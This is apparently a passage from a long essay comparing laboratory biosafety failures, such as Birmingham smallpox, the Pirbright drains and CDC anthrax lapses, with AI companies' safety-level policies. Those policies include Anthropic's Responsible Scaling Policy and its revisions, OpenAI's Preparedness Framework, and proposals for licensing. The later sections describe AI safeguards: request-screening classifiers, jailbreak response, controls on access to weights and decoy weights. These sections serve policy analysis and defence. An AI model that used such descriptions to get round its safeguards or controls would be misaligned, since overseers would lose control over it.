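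The opposite view, which also supports fixed containment levels, is that it is dangerous to let workers decide which rules matter. Chan's case fits this view better. He decided that the virus had died and that alcohol would be enough, and he was wrong about both. He was also an expert, and expertise is usually the argument for trusting someone's judgement. Experts do know more about the microbe, but they have also worked more days without an accident, and they are no less likely to be rushing for a flight. That kind of pressure nearly always pushes people towards taking fewer precautions.

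Even so, the strictness of the rule may have contributed. If there had been an approved way to clean up a small spill in half an hour, Chan might have used it. A procedure that takes several hours is safe only if people carry it out, so whoever writes it should consider what a tired person will do at the end of a 14-hour day.

The two arguments can be reconciled, because the first is about which rules an institution should have and the second is about who may set them aside. An institution can cut rules that have little evidence behind them and still refuse to let individuals make exceptions at the bench. Workers who think a rule is pointless would need a quick way to challenge it and an answer within days, because they would otherwise make exceptions without telling anyone.

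### Remedies

Greene and colleagues found many proposals for improving scientists' attitudes to safety but little evaluation of whether any of them worked. One proposal that institutions have tried is the listening visit, in which biosafety staff attend a laboratory's regular meeting, promise that it isn't an inspection, and ask the scientists to explain the risks in their field and how the rules could be less of a burden. The scientists have to think through the dangers aloud, and the staff may hear about a pointless rule before people start ignoring it. The biosafety committee at the University of Wisconsin–Madison makes similar friendly outreach visits. Its staff say that later dealings with the laboratories go more smoothly, but they are judging their own programme, and smoother dealings don't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

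A second approach is to change what members of a laboratory expect of each other. The best test of this was a randomised trial, published in 2020, about authorship rather than safety. Social psychologists held structured discussions in laboratories about how to decide the order of authors on a paper, which, like safety, is a subject that junior scientists find awkward to raise. In a pilot, they had noticed that principal investigators who disliked the idea could pressure their staff into keeping quiet, sometimes without meaning to, so they recruited junior members to help lead the discussions. Four months later, members of these laboratories were much more likely to say that they used a formal authorship policy.

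The method might work for respirators and spills, and having a junior colleague lead the discussion is a sensible way to counter deference. But a laboratory agrees on an authorship policy once, whereas people choose every day, often when alone, whether to wear a respirator. The trial also relied on self-reports. A trial of safety practices would need observers, or at least a count of used respirators.

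Greene and colleagues (2025) suggest telling scientists that most of their peers feel responsible for managing risks, which could encourage them to speak up at meetings. This needs care, because their survey also shows that most scientists consider the risks less often than they think they should, and a person who hears that may conclude that neglect is normal.

Laboratories can also monitor workers, but cameras do little to prevent violations if nobody checks the footage until after an accident. In 2021 a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, caught COVID-19 in a Taipei laboratory. Investigators used surveillance footage and other evidence to work out how it had happened (Taipei Times, 2021). They found several violations, including a failure to wear proper protective gear (Focus Taiwan, *Safety rule violations at COVID-19 lab led to infection*, 2021).

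The strongest evidence comes from hospitals, and it supports equipment that protects people whether or not they cooperate. In 2010 William Tosini and colleagues compared needle-stick injuries at 61 French hospitals that used several designs of safety needle. Needles that covered themselves automatically had the lowest injury rate. Among those nurses had to activate, designs that took less effort had lower rates. The hospitals did not assign the needles at random, and some designs may have been used for riskier tasks, but one would expect this pattern if busy people skip steps.

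Laboratories can apply the same idea by replacing glass with plastic, or by buying centrifuges that won't open while spinning. This approach is limited because people can usually get round the equipment. The cabinet in Taipei would have protected Chan if he had left it closed. A lock that stayed shut until the decontamination cycle had finished might have stopped him, but he had a plane to catch, which would have given him a strong incentive to look for a way to override it.

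## Why laboratory heads, institutions and funders go easy on safety

Chan's institute let him work 14-hour shifts alone in a BSL-4 laboratory. Workers can only be as careful as their time and equipment allow, and other people decide both. Laboratory heads choose how much work to take on, institutions choose what to repair, and funders choose what to pay for. As the cost model showed, all three may bear only a small part of the loss if a microbe escapes. Official inquiries into accidents describe these decisions in detail, but are better evidence of what people did than of why. They also cover only laboratories where something went wrong.

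### A deadline in Birmingham

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. The world's last known natural case had been in October 1977. Parker worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died on September 11. Her mother caught the disease from her and recovered, and officials quarantined more than 300 people. Henry Bedson, the professor who ran the laboratory, died by suicide while Parker was ill.

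*Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980) describes a laboratory working against a deadline. WHO was reducing the number of laboratories that held smallpox virus, to make accidents less likely, and in 1977 it decided that Birmingham would not be one of the few to keep it. Bedson proposed to finish his research by the end of 1978. That May he received 22 more strains, and the pace and scale of the work increased, perhaps as much as tenfold.

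The laboratory's rules required staff to handle open virus only inside the safety cabinet, but the cabinet was too small for this much work. Staff sometimes had as many as 90 dishes to process in one session and did part of the job on the bench. They also walked in and out of the smallpox room to use equipment next door without changing their gowns and gloves. Bedson was busy with teaching and administration, and a researcher who did much of the work told the inquiry that he had never supervised her when she handled live smallpox virus.

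The deadline also made safety improvements look like a waste of money. The laboratory did not meet the standards WHO had recommended in 1977. Before WHO's inspectors visited in May 1978, Bedson wrote that upgrading the laboratory would be "quite unjustified" so close to the end of the work. WHO, which helped to fund the research, replied that the expected benefit far exceeded the minimal risk. Its inspectors then reported "considerable reservations", but WHO let the work continue.

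This reasoning has some merit, because an airlock costs the same whether a laboratory uses it for seven months or 20 years. But the risk in those seven months depended on how much virus the staff handled. Bedson assured WHO in June that the scale of his work had been declining since 1973, but Shooter found that it had not declined.

Haste is only a partial explanation. The amount of smallpox work had already tripled by March 1977, before the closure was settled, and the inquiry found no sign that the university had refused money for safety. No one proved how Parker caught the virus, though her strain was indistinguishable from one the laboratory had handled in late July. Shooter's team thought the virus had most probably travelled up a service duct to a room where she often used the telephone, but a colleague who visited both the laboratory and her studio might also have carried it.

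The Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the university, and the magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. The university said that this cleared it of any fault and that much of Shooter's assessment was wrong. When the government published the report in 1980, the minister described the route of infection as unexplained in the foreword. The inquiry is therefore good evidence that staff took shortcuts as the work grew, but it can't establish which shortcut, if any, led to Parker's death.

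### The drains at Pirbright

The 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth virus from Pirbright shows why institutions put off repairs. The Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine company Merial shared a drainage system there. Both disinfected their liquid waste, but some virus could survive. The waste then flowed through buried pipes to a treatment plant that was supposed to destroy what remained, so containment depended on the pipes not leaking.

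Merial grew foot-and-mouth virus in batches of 6,000 litres. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, calculated that even if disinfection destroyed 99.99% of the virus left in the waste from two batches that July, about a billion infectious units would have entered the drains. A survey of the drains after the outbreak found corrosion, misaligned joints and roots growing into the pipes.

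The institute, Merial, the agriculture department (Defra) and the research council that owned the site had been writing to each other about replacing the pipes since 2003, but by 2007 nobody had provided the money. They were concerned about the cost, the specification and how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility, and plans to redevelop the site kept changing.

Each of them had a reason to wait. Whoever paid would mainly protect farmers outside the site and spare the others the expense. New laboratories were also due by about 2012, which made spending on the old site less attractive, much as the closure had in Birmingham. Yet some money was available. Hilary Benn, the environment secretary, told MPs that £31 million had been spent on the site and that the drains had not come up in discussions of how to use the money, according to the House of Commons' *Select Committee on Environment,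 Food and Rural Affairs Minutes of Evidence*. Benn was defending his own department, which had licensed the site.

The people involved also knew different things about the drains. Merial's site director thought it very likely that live virus was entering them. The biosafety officer at the institute, which ran the treatment plant, did not know that live virus was entering the drains. Defra's inspector did know, and trusted the plant to destroy the virus.

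The disease reached eight farms, and officials had 2,160 animals slaughtered. Spratt thought the most likely explanation was that virus from Merial's waste leaked from the drains to the surface and vehicles carried it to a farm. He found no direct proof and warned that the cause might never be established.

### Late reports at Texas A&M

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella* while cleaning laboratory equipment, and the university did not immediately tell CDC, although the select agent rules required it to. Two months later, three other workers were exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, according to CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. The public learned of both incidents through the Sunshine Project, a non-profit that monitored biodefence research and had obtained the university's documents under freedom of information law.

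Texas A&M had a lot to lose. The Sunshine Project was looking into laboratories that were competing to host a new national biodefence facility, and the university's laboratory was affiliated with a centre that had an $18 million grant from the Department of Homeland Security. CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* reported that the university told CDC about the *Brucella* case in April 2007, a year after doctors had confirmed it.

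The obvious explanation for the delays is that somebody wanted to protect the university's reputation and grants, but this is an inference. A university official said the university's policy had not required it to report mere exposure to Q fever until April 2007, according to Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports*. That could explain the delay in reporting the three workers' exposure, but not the delay in reporting a confirmed infection, for which the university gave no reason.

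On June 30, 2007, CDC ordered Texas A&M to stop all select agent work. In September the university proposed a fine of $10,000. Most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, a record for select agent violations. Elsa Murano, its new president, said she had proposed such a large sum so that the research could restart sooner (CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*, 2008). The health department's inspector general had alleged, among other things, that the university failed to correct problems found in annual inspections. As in all such settlements, the university denied liability, according to HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*.

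Before this case, fines gave institutions little reason to report. If a university expected a $50,000 fine and thought it had a one in five chance of being caught, staying silent would cost it $10,000 on average, trivial beside an $18 million grant. The suspension was a far heavier penalty, and had lasted more than seven months by the time of the settlement.

### Confidence at CDC

CDC, which suspended Texas A&M, had serious lapses of its own. In June 2014, staff in a BSL-3 bioterrorism laboratory at CDC sent anthrax samples they believed were dead to colleagues in BSL-2 laboratories. On June 13 a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a test plate, which meant the samples might have been live. CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 people. None developed symptoms, and later experiments suggested the samples had probably been harmless.

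CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, testified that the main cause was that no senior scientist had reviewed and approved a written plan for the experiment (Frieden, in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*). The staff also used a virulent strain when a less dangerous one would have worked, and did not know of published research showing that their method of killing the bacteria was inadequate. Yet part of this laboratory's job was to support other laboratories that test for such microbes. It had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent live anthrax to two other laboratories.

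CDC had also shipped live botulism bacteria in 2006 and discovered in 2009 that it had sent out the wrong strain of *Brucella*. The H5N1 contamination described earlier happened in March 2014. An agriculture department laboratory discovered it in May and told the CDC influenza laboratory, but Frieden did not hear about it until July. When a reporter asked whether staff were afraid to tell their managers, he called the delay "very unusual" for CDC and unacceptable, according to ISHN's *CDC chief on recent lab incidents*.

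At a congressional hearing on July 16, Frieden said CDC had missed a pattern, which he called "an insufficient culture of safety" (Sheridan, *US health chief admits 'pattern' of safety failures*, 2014). He explained that the agency had responded to each incident separately (Nextgov, *The Pattern in CDC's Mishandling of Anthrax, Bird Flu and Botulism*, 2014). Outside specialists were harsher and described an apparent "culture of hubris" among researchers (The Christian Science Monitor, *Lapses at high-security CDC labs reveal culture of negligence*, 2014).

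Hubris is hard to prove, but people who believe they work at an excellent institution can easily treat each accident there as an exception. Outsiders also give too much weight to reputation. In 1976 a British government inspector recommended approving the Birmingham laboratory, which had no airlock, shower or changing room, partly because Bedson was reputable, experienced and safety-conscious. The inspector spent half a day there, saw no smallpox work in progress and accepted Bedson's assurances.

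Blaming "culture" is also convenient for a director, because it avoids blaming anyone in particular. The failure to review the anthrax experiment was much more specific and easier to fix. Frieden closed the laboratory, stopped transfers out of all CDC's BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories until each had been checked, and promised to put one person in charge of laboratory safety. He also warned that more reports of problems might reflect better reporting. In December 2014 CDC announced that a technician might have been exposed to Ebola after staff sent the wrong samples to a less secure laboratory.

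### A cheaper level as a selling point

Scientists also compete for grants, and BSL-2 space is much cheaper than BSL-3 space, so working at the lower level lets them offer more research for the same money.

In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied animal viruses, asked DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund DEFUSE, a project on bat coronaviruses. Its partners included the Wuhan Institute of Virology and Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina. Drafts of the proposal described the work as highly cost-effective because it could be done at BSL-2, whereas some other bat viruses require BSL-4. Baric warned in a comment on one draft that American researchers would be alarmed to learn that such viruses might be grown at BSL-2 in China. DARPA did not fund the proposal.

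The drafts became public after U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, obtained them. EcoHealth has stressed that DARPA rejected the project and that the work was never done. Its president, Peter Daszak, has said that Baric's laboratory would have done the genetic engineering, and that Chinese rules allowed BSL-2 for bat coronaviruses that were not known to infect people. Baric told congressional investigators in 2024 that he thought this kind of work belonged at BSL-3.

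Many virologists think COVID-19 spread from animals sold at a market in Wuhan, while others suspect a laboratory accident, and US intelligence agencies have disagreed about its origin. An unfunded proposal cannot settle the question, and there is no public evidence that anyone carried out the project.

The drafts are more useful as an example of an incentive that exists whatever caused the pandemic. Choosing a cheaper biosafety level is acceptable if a risk assessment supports it, and a funder should care about value for money. But an applicant who concludes that BSL-2 is enough has a better chance of winning the grant, and the funder gets more experiments for its money, so neither has much reason to question the assessment.

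### Moving work to places with lighter rules

If the same experiment needs BSL-3 in North Carolina but only BSL-2 in Wuhan, a scientist can save money by doing it in Wuhan. Nobody knows how often this happens. Scientists also have good scientific reasons to work abroad, since the bats or patients they study may live there and local colleagues know them best. The mixed changes in foreign collaboration on Ebola and anthrax after 2002, described earlier, do not suggest that scientists generally moved their work abroad to avoid strict rules.

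There is better evidence that distance weakens oversight. In January 2023 the US health department's inspector general reported that NIH and EcoHealth had not effectively monitored EcoHealth's grants, some of which paid for research at the Wuhan institute. EcoHealth had submitted one progress report almost two years late and blamed NIH's online system for the delay. NIH later asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks but did not get them. A funder can stop paying a foreign laboratory, but it needs the host country's permission to send inspectors.

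The July 2026 funding ban also applies abroad, which removes one reason for moving dangerous gain-of-function research there, but a scientist with private or foreign money can still move it.

### Committees that review their colleagues

Bedson held several of the jobs that should have kept a check on him. He was responsible for safety in his own laboratory, and from 1977 he chaired the university's committee on dangerous microbes. He also belonged to the national advisory group that had recommended approving the laboratory. The university committee did not meet after February 1977, and the university learned of WHO's criticisms only after Parker's diagnosis.

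American biosafety committees have outside members, and NIH's rules keep members from approving their own projects. But a scientist who objects to a colleague's experiment may later need that colleague's support, and the institution that appoints the committee receives part of most grants to cover its overheads. The self-attestations under the July 2026 policy create similar conflicts of interest.

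Audits suggest that some biosafety committees barely functioned. In 2004 the Sunshine Project asked hundreds of US committees for their minutes. Many could not or would not provide useful records, and some appeared to have hardly met. Margaret Race and Edward Hammond reported in 2008 that serious compliance problems had continued. Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, was a campaigner, and poor minutes do not prove that a committee reviewed experiments badly. However, a committee can't review experiments if it never meets, and NIH could have found any such committees by asking for the same records.

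Self-review also has advantages, and some evidence for them comes from Birmingham. In 1975 Bedson helped to inspect his own department. The team found that staff were taking smallpox-infected waste to the basement before disinfecting it, and recommended that they stop. Three outside inspectors from WHO, who came later, did less well. They did not comment on the open-bench work or the ducts that worried the inquiry. Four of the six members of Shooter's team belonged to the advisory group that had approved the laboratory, and they still concluded that the group's advice had been wrong.

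Colleagues are therefore useful sources of information, but they don't have to make the decision. Shooter thought the university could easily have found other experts to inspect Bedson's department. A committee could likewise question the investigator's closest colleagues and then leave the vote to people from other departments or institutions.

### Funders that police their own research

A funder that also enforces safety has reasons to be lenient. With a fixed budget, stricter containment means fewer experiments, and if the funder finds a serious fault, it may have to explain why it chose that laboratory. WHO helped to pay for Bedson's research and also inspected his laboratory. Defra funded about 65% of the work at the institute it inspected at Pirbright. Spratt said this could be perceived as a conflict of interest, but did not claim that it had made the inspectors lenient.

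NIH also has this double role, and it has had lapses on its own campus. In 2014 a scientist found decades-old vials of smallpox there, in a laboratory that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used. A review panel found that neither agency's policies made any one person fully responsible for the space and its contents, according to The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*.

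The Government Accountability Office found similar weaknesses in 2016, when it examined eight federal departments that had high-containment laboratories. It found that many of their safety policies were incomplete or out of date. Some agencies did not routinely pass inspection results to senior officials, so those officials could not notice a pattern like the one at CDC. In a second report that year, it counted 21 incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill a dangerous microbe completely before treating it as dead. The select agent programme had initially identified only ten of them.

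One argument for letting funders enforce the rules anyway is that they understand the research and can stop paying for it without going to court. Someone else could inspect the laboratory and publish the results, which would make it harder for the funder to ignore a problem.

### What careful institutions do differently

Accidents can be very expensive for institutions as well as the public. Merial lost its licence to handle the virus in August 2007, regained it in November and lost it again two weeks later after another leak. A closure can also do lasting damage, as it did at Fort Detrick. The threat of such losses should make managers careful, but the losses often fall on someone else. Murano had been president of Texas A&M for about six weeks when she announced the $1 million fine for events that began two years earlier.

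Many institutions do more than the rules require, as UCLA and Mount Sinai did with the COVID-19 virus. Even the Birmingham laboratory was strict about vaccinating its own people. Bedson vaccinated its staff every year and everyone else in the department every two years, and offered the vaccine to their families. In 1973 the university decided to offer it to every department in the medical school, but staff in Parker's department, upstairs from the laboratory, could not remember receiving an offer.

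No one has systematically compared safe laboratories with unsafe ones, so the inquiries' recommendations are informed but untested judgements. Money helps but isn't enough to make a laboratory safe. Spratt thought the outbreak more likely came from Merial, which had modern laboratories, than from the institute at Pirbright, where they were very old. He argued that safety depends more on suitable procedures, regular testing and a strong safety culture than on the age of a building.

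Both British inquiries recommended making safety oversight more independent. Merial's site director also led on biosafety, and Spratt recommended giving the biosafety role to someone free of commercial pressure. Shooter recommended that the most dangerous laboratories be reviewed every year, and that inspectors use a checklist, read the laboratory's records and interview the people who would do the work. A half-day conversation with the professor had not revealed most of what mattered. The Pirbright letters suggest that someone must also own each piece of shared equipment and have a budget to repair it.

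Shooter's team also thought that an airlock, a shower and a changing room would have made it much harder for the Birmingham staff to slip into bad habits. This kind of protection later had a small test at Pirbright. Before Merial restarted work in November 2007, regulators made it and the institute change their facilities and procedures. Within two weeks a faulty valve released live virus into the drains again, but this time the drainage and treatment system contained it. However, the institute, which ran the treatment plant, said nobody had told it that Merial was making vaccine again, although Merial's new licence required the two to agree on how they would share information.

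## How AI companies borrowed the idea of safety levels

The British inquiries recommended better rules after a virus had escaped. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, tried to write rules before any catastrophe had happened, as the biologists at Asilomar had done in 1975. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was a voluntary promise to strengthen the company's safeguards as its models became more capable. Anthropic modelled the policy's tiers, called AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely on the biosafety levels.

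### The original levels

ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave information that was too unreliable, or too easy to find with a search engine, to matter much. Anthropic placed its 2023 models at this level. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to write tests for each new level by the time it had built a model at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels.

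A model's performance on tests of dangerous abilities triggered the move to a higher level, and the company had to run these tests at least every three months. They were supposed to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the next level. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic pledged to pause training or hold back the release if a model became too capable before the safeguards were ready. It kept this pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

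ASL-3 required one set of safeguards to stop users from getting dangerous help and another to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In October 2024 Anthropic published its plans for both. It would vet customers who needed looser limits, and use smaller AI models called classifiers to screen requests and answers as they appeared. It would also run slower checks afterwards and respond quickly to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round the safeguards. To protect the weights, it would give nobody standing access to them without a colleague's approval, and use decoy files of fake weights to help expose intruders.

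Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out. CDC had reasoned similarly when it recommended BSL-3 for growing SARS-CoV-2 in 2020. But eight days before it applied the safeguards, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without working safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. This may be right, but Anthropic could make the change without outside approval, while a laboratory that wanted to go below the NIH minimum would have needed NIH's agreement.

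### The two systems compared

| | US biosafety levels | Anthropic's levels, 2023 to 2025 | Anthropic's policy since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is classified | Planned work with a microbe | At first models, later also sets of safeguards | Abilities, each paired with an argument for safety |
| When | Before the work starts, and again when it changes | At intervals during development, and before release | In a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for much more capable models |
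| On what evidence | Published data on the microbe and an assessment of each task | Tests of the model | Tests, plus evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| Who decides | The investigator proposes and a committee reviews. NIH must approve exceptions below its minimum | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee who oversees the policy | The same two people, with the board's approval in some cases |
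| Legal force | Advice, a funding condition or law, depending on the microbe and the funder | None of its own | None of its own, though California law sets separate duties |

Anthropic at first used "ASL" for both the model and its safeguards, much as people say "a Level 3 organism" when they mean a microbe in Risk Group 3. In October 2024 it began using capability thresholds to describe what a model could do, as risk groups describe microbes, and kept ASLs for the safeguards. This was an improvement because the same model may need different safeguards when customers use it than when a few trusted employees test it.

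The last row makes the laboratories look more tightly regulated than some of them are. A company that grows unlisted microbes without NIH money follows the containment rules mainly by choice, much as Anthropic follows its own policy. But most university laboratories have a committee with outside members and a funder that can stop paying, while nobody outside Anthropic had to approve a decision under its original policy.

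In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and that in one area the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses had mattered little for safety. It then extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Both changes had sensible reasons, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence. But the company didn't need anyone else's permission to judge its lapses harmless or to relax the requirements it had missed.

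OpenAI uses two thresholds instead of numbered levels. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability if it could create new ones. OpenAI applies the thresholds separately to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so unrelated dangers aren't combined into one rating. Models with High capability need safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic changed its own policy for a similar reason ten months later.

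### What version 3.0 removed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped its general pledge not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides the old commitments into two lists: what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic said of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

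Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the total risk depends on every company that builds powerful AI. If one careful company stopped, it would lose its influence, and the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Second, it had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, because nobody could say in advance which tests and safeguards would work.

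The second reason is familiar from biology, where WHO moved from fixed levels to case-by-case judgement in 2020. Anthropic has made the same move, and now asks developers to make a strong argument that a model is safe. But WHO kept a set of core requirements for every laboratory. Anthropic has kept something similar for one danger. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop models from helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For more advanced model abilities, it has set out plans and goals but no new level.

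The first reason has no real counterpart in the biosafety rules. A virologist could argue that if she doesn't do a risky experiment, someone with a worse laboratory will. She might be right, but neither the BMBL nor the NIH Guidelines allows less containment for that reason. Anthropic's case is stronger in one respect, because AI companies compete for customers and staff, and a company that falls far behind may lose its influence over how others behave. But every company in a race can make the same argument at once, which weakens it.

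Anthropic has kept some commitments to delay. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version in force in July, the company will delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of everyone else and can't yet make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither commitment applies in a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Since April the policy has stated that the company may, but need not, pause in other circumstances.

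Public goals and more disclosure have replaced the pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable and says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company, but does not treat them as hard commitments. Such goals can still lead to results. In February, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system to do this and, by its own assessment, met the goal in October, almost three months early.

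Critics object mainly to the loss of the pledge. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin charged that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot show that the risk is under control. He also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document to comply with the law, and that this document has no binding provisions on models used only internally.

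Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, including its support for California's AI safety law, aggressive filtering of biological content and a delay to its Mythos model. Thezvi agreed that they had. The decisions are fair evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but Calvin had complained that the company was no longer bound to act on that concern. Bedson's reputation for caution was also partly deserved, and it led an inspector to ask too little about his laboratory.

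### The threshold that Anthropic reached in November 2026

The policy's most demanding threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, and the gains compound. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so two years' progress in one would be a gain of roughly 81 times.

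Anthropic revised this definition twice in five months. In April it specified that it meant the pace of AI progress rather than researchers' productivity, which is probably easier to double. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Each revision ruled out a reading under which the company might have crossed the threshold sooner. Biologists also change their classifications, as NIH did with West Nile virus, but the laboratories that work with a virus do not define its risk group.

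METR, an outside group that tests AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on November 5, 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

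Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this claim on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A document about its newest model, dated the day before the filing, had said the model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

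The announcement is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic would keep moving the threshold to avoid reaching it. It also shows that reaching the threshold now has few automatic consequences. A highly capable model triggers the conditional promises to delay and an outside review of any risk report with important parts removed, but the policy doesn't require the company to stop. The 2025 version would have required it to stop if it crossed a threshold without the required safeguards.

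### Lessons from the select agent programme

In 2023, Anderson-Samways and Acharya looked beyond biology's numbered safety levels and studied the select agent programme, because its regulators face some of the same difficulties as regulators of AI. In both fields, the risks are uncertain and change quickly, governments have few experts, and harm may arise during development as well as after release. They saw the programme as a precedent for licensing AI development, so that a company would need permission to train a dangerous model as well as to sell one.

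The programme is a good precedent because it covers private companies and can stop work before anything escapes. But it mostly licenses people to hold microbes that experts have already studied. Training a new AI model is closer to an experiment that might make a virus more dangerous, because the regulator has to judge something that does not exist yet. The rules for such experiments are much worse, with vague terms in both the 2017 framework and the July 2026 policy.

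A licence for AI could avoid part of this problem by applying to every training run above a certain size, whatever the developer expects from it. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs, so a regulator would have far fewer organisations to inspect than the 230 in the select agent programme. However, the size of a run is only a rough indication of how dangerous the model will be, and better methods may let a smaller run produce an equally capable model.

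Amodei now supports something close to a licence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legislation to slow it down. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, and that regulators could block training, internal use or release. An outside body could then force a company to stop, which Anthropic no longer commits to doing on its own.

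Anderson-Samways and Acharya also used the programme to warn about relying on checklists. A company can tick every item and still be unsafe, and a list leaves out whatever its writers did not foresee. In biology, the 2012 list of agents for special review omitted the SARS virus. But scientists can interpret the general test of risk in the July 2026 policy in their own favour. Anthropic acknowledges that its new approach has the same difficulty, since developers may have very different ideas of a good safety argument.

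An AI regulator could adopt a compromise modeled on NIH's minimum levels, which committees can raise but not lower. It could require a short list of easily checked safeguards, such as controls on who can copy the weights, and ask the company for a reasoned argument about everything else. The company could add safeguards freely but would need an outsider's consent to remove one.

The study also lists governments' lack of expertise as an obstacle. CDC has expert staff partly because it runs laboratories, which also makes it somewhat less independent as a regulator. AI regulators may face a similar choice between expertise and independence if most people who understand the largest models have worked for the companies that build them.

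Two government agencies write the BMBL for every laboratory, so an inspector or funder can hold different laboratories to the same text. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its policy for itself. The BMBL has had six editions since 1984, while Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Frequent revision makes sense in such a fast-moving field, but it leaves employees and outsiders little time to learn a rule before it changes.

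### How a model differs from a microbe

Biologists can usually look up how a microbe spreads and how severe a disease it causes. AI developers have to find out what a new model can do by testing it, and the model may have abilities that the tests fail to bring out. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Biologists have less to look up when a microbe is new, as SARS-CoV-2 was in early 2020. But laboratories began with strict containment for that virus and relaxed it later, whereas AI companies have usually added safeguards as their models improved.

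Stolen model weights are also easier to copy than a stolen pathogen. A thief needs skill and equipment to grow what is in a vial, but a model's weights are already a complete working copy, and making more costs almost nothing. A virus that spreads between people copies itself too, but an outbreak can be stopped, as Taiwan's SARS epidemic was. Once a model's weights are on the internet, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. For the most dangerous abilities, Anthropic recommends security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, a level meant to withstand most ordinary operations by the best state hackers. In its own plans, Anthropic promises research towards that kind of security but gives no date for reaching it.

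A laboratory can also lock its microbes away from the public, whereas an AI company earns its money by letting the public use its models. Most of the company's safeguards therefore have to work while millions of strangers use the model, some of them trying to get around those safeguards. But if the company runs the model on its own computers, it can correct a fault for every user at once, which a laboratory can't do with a virus that has escaped.

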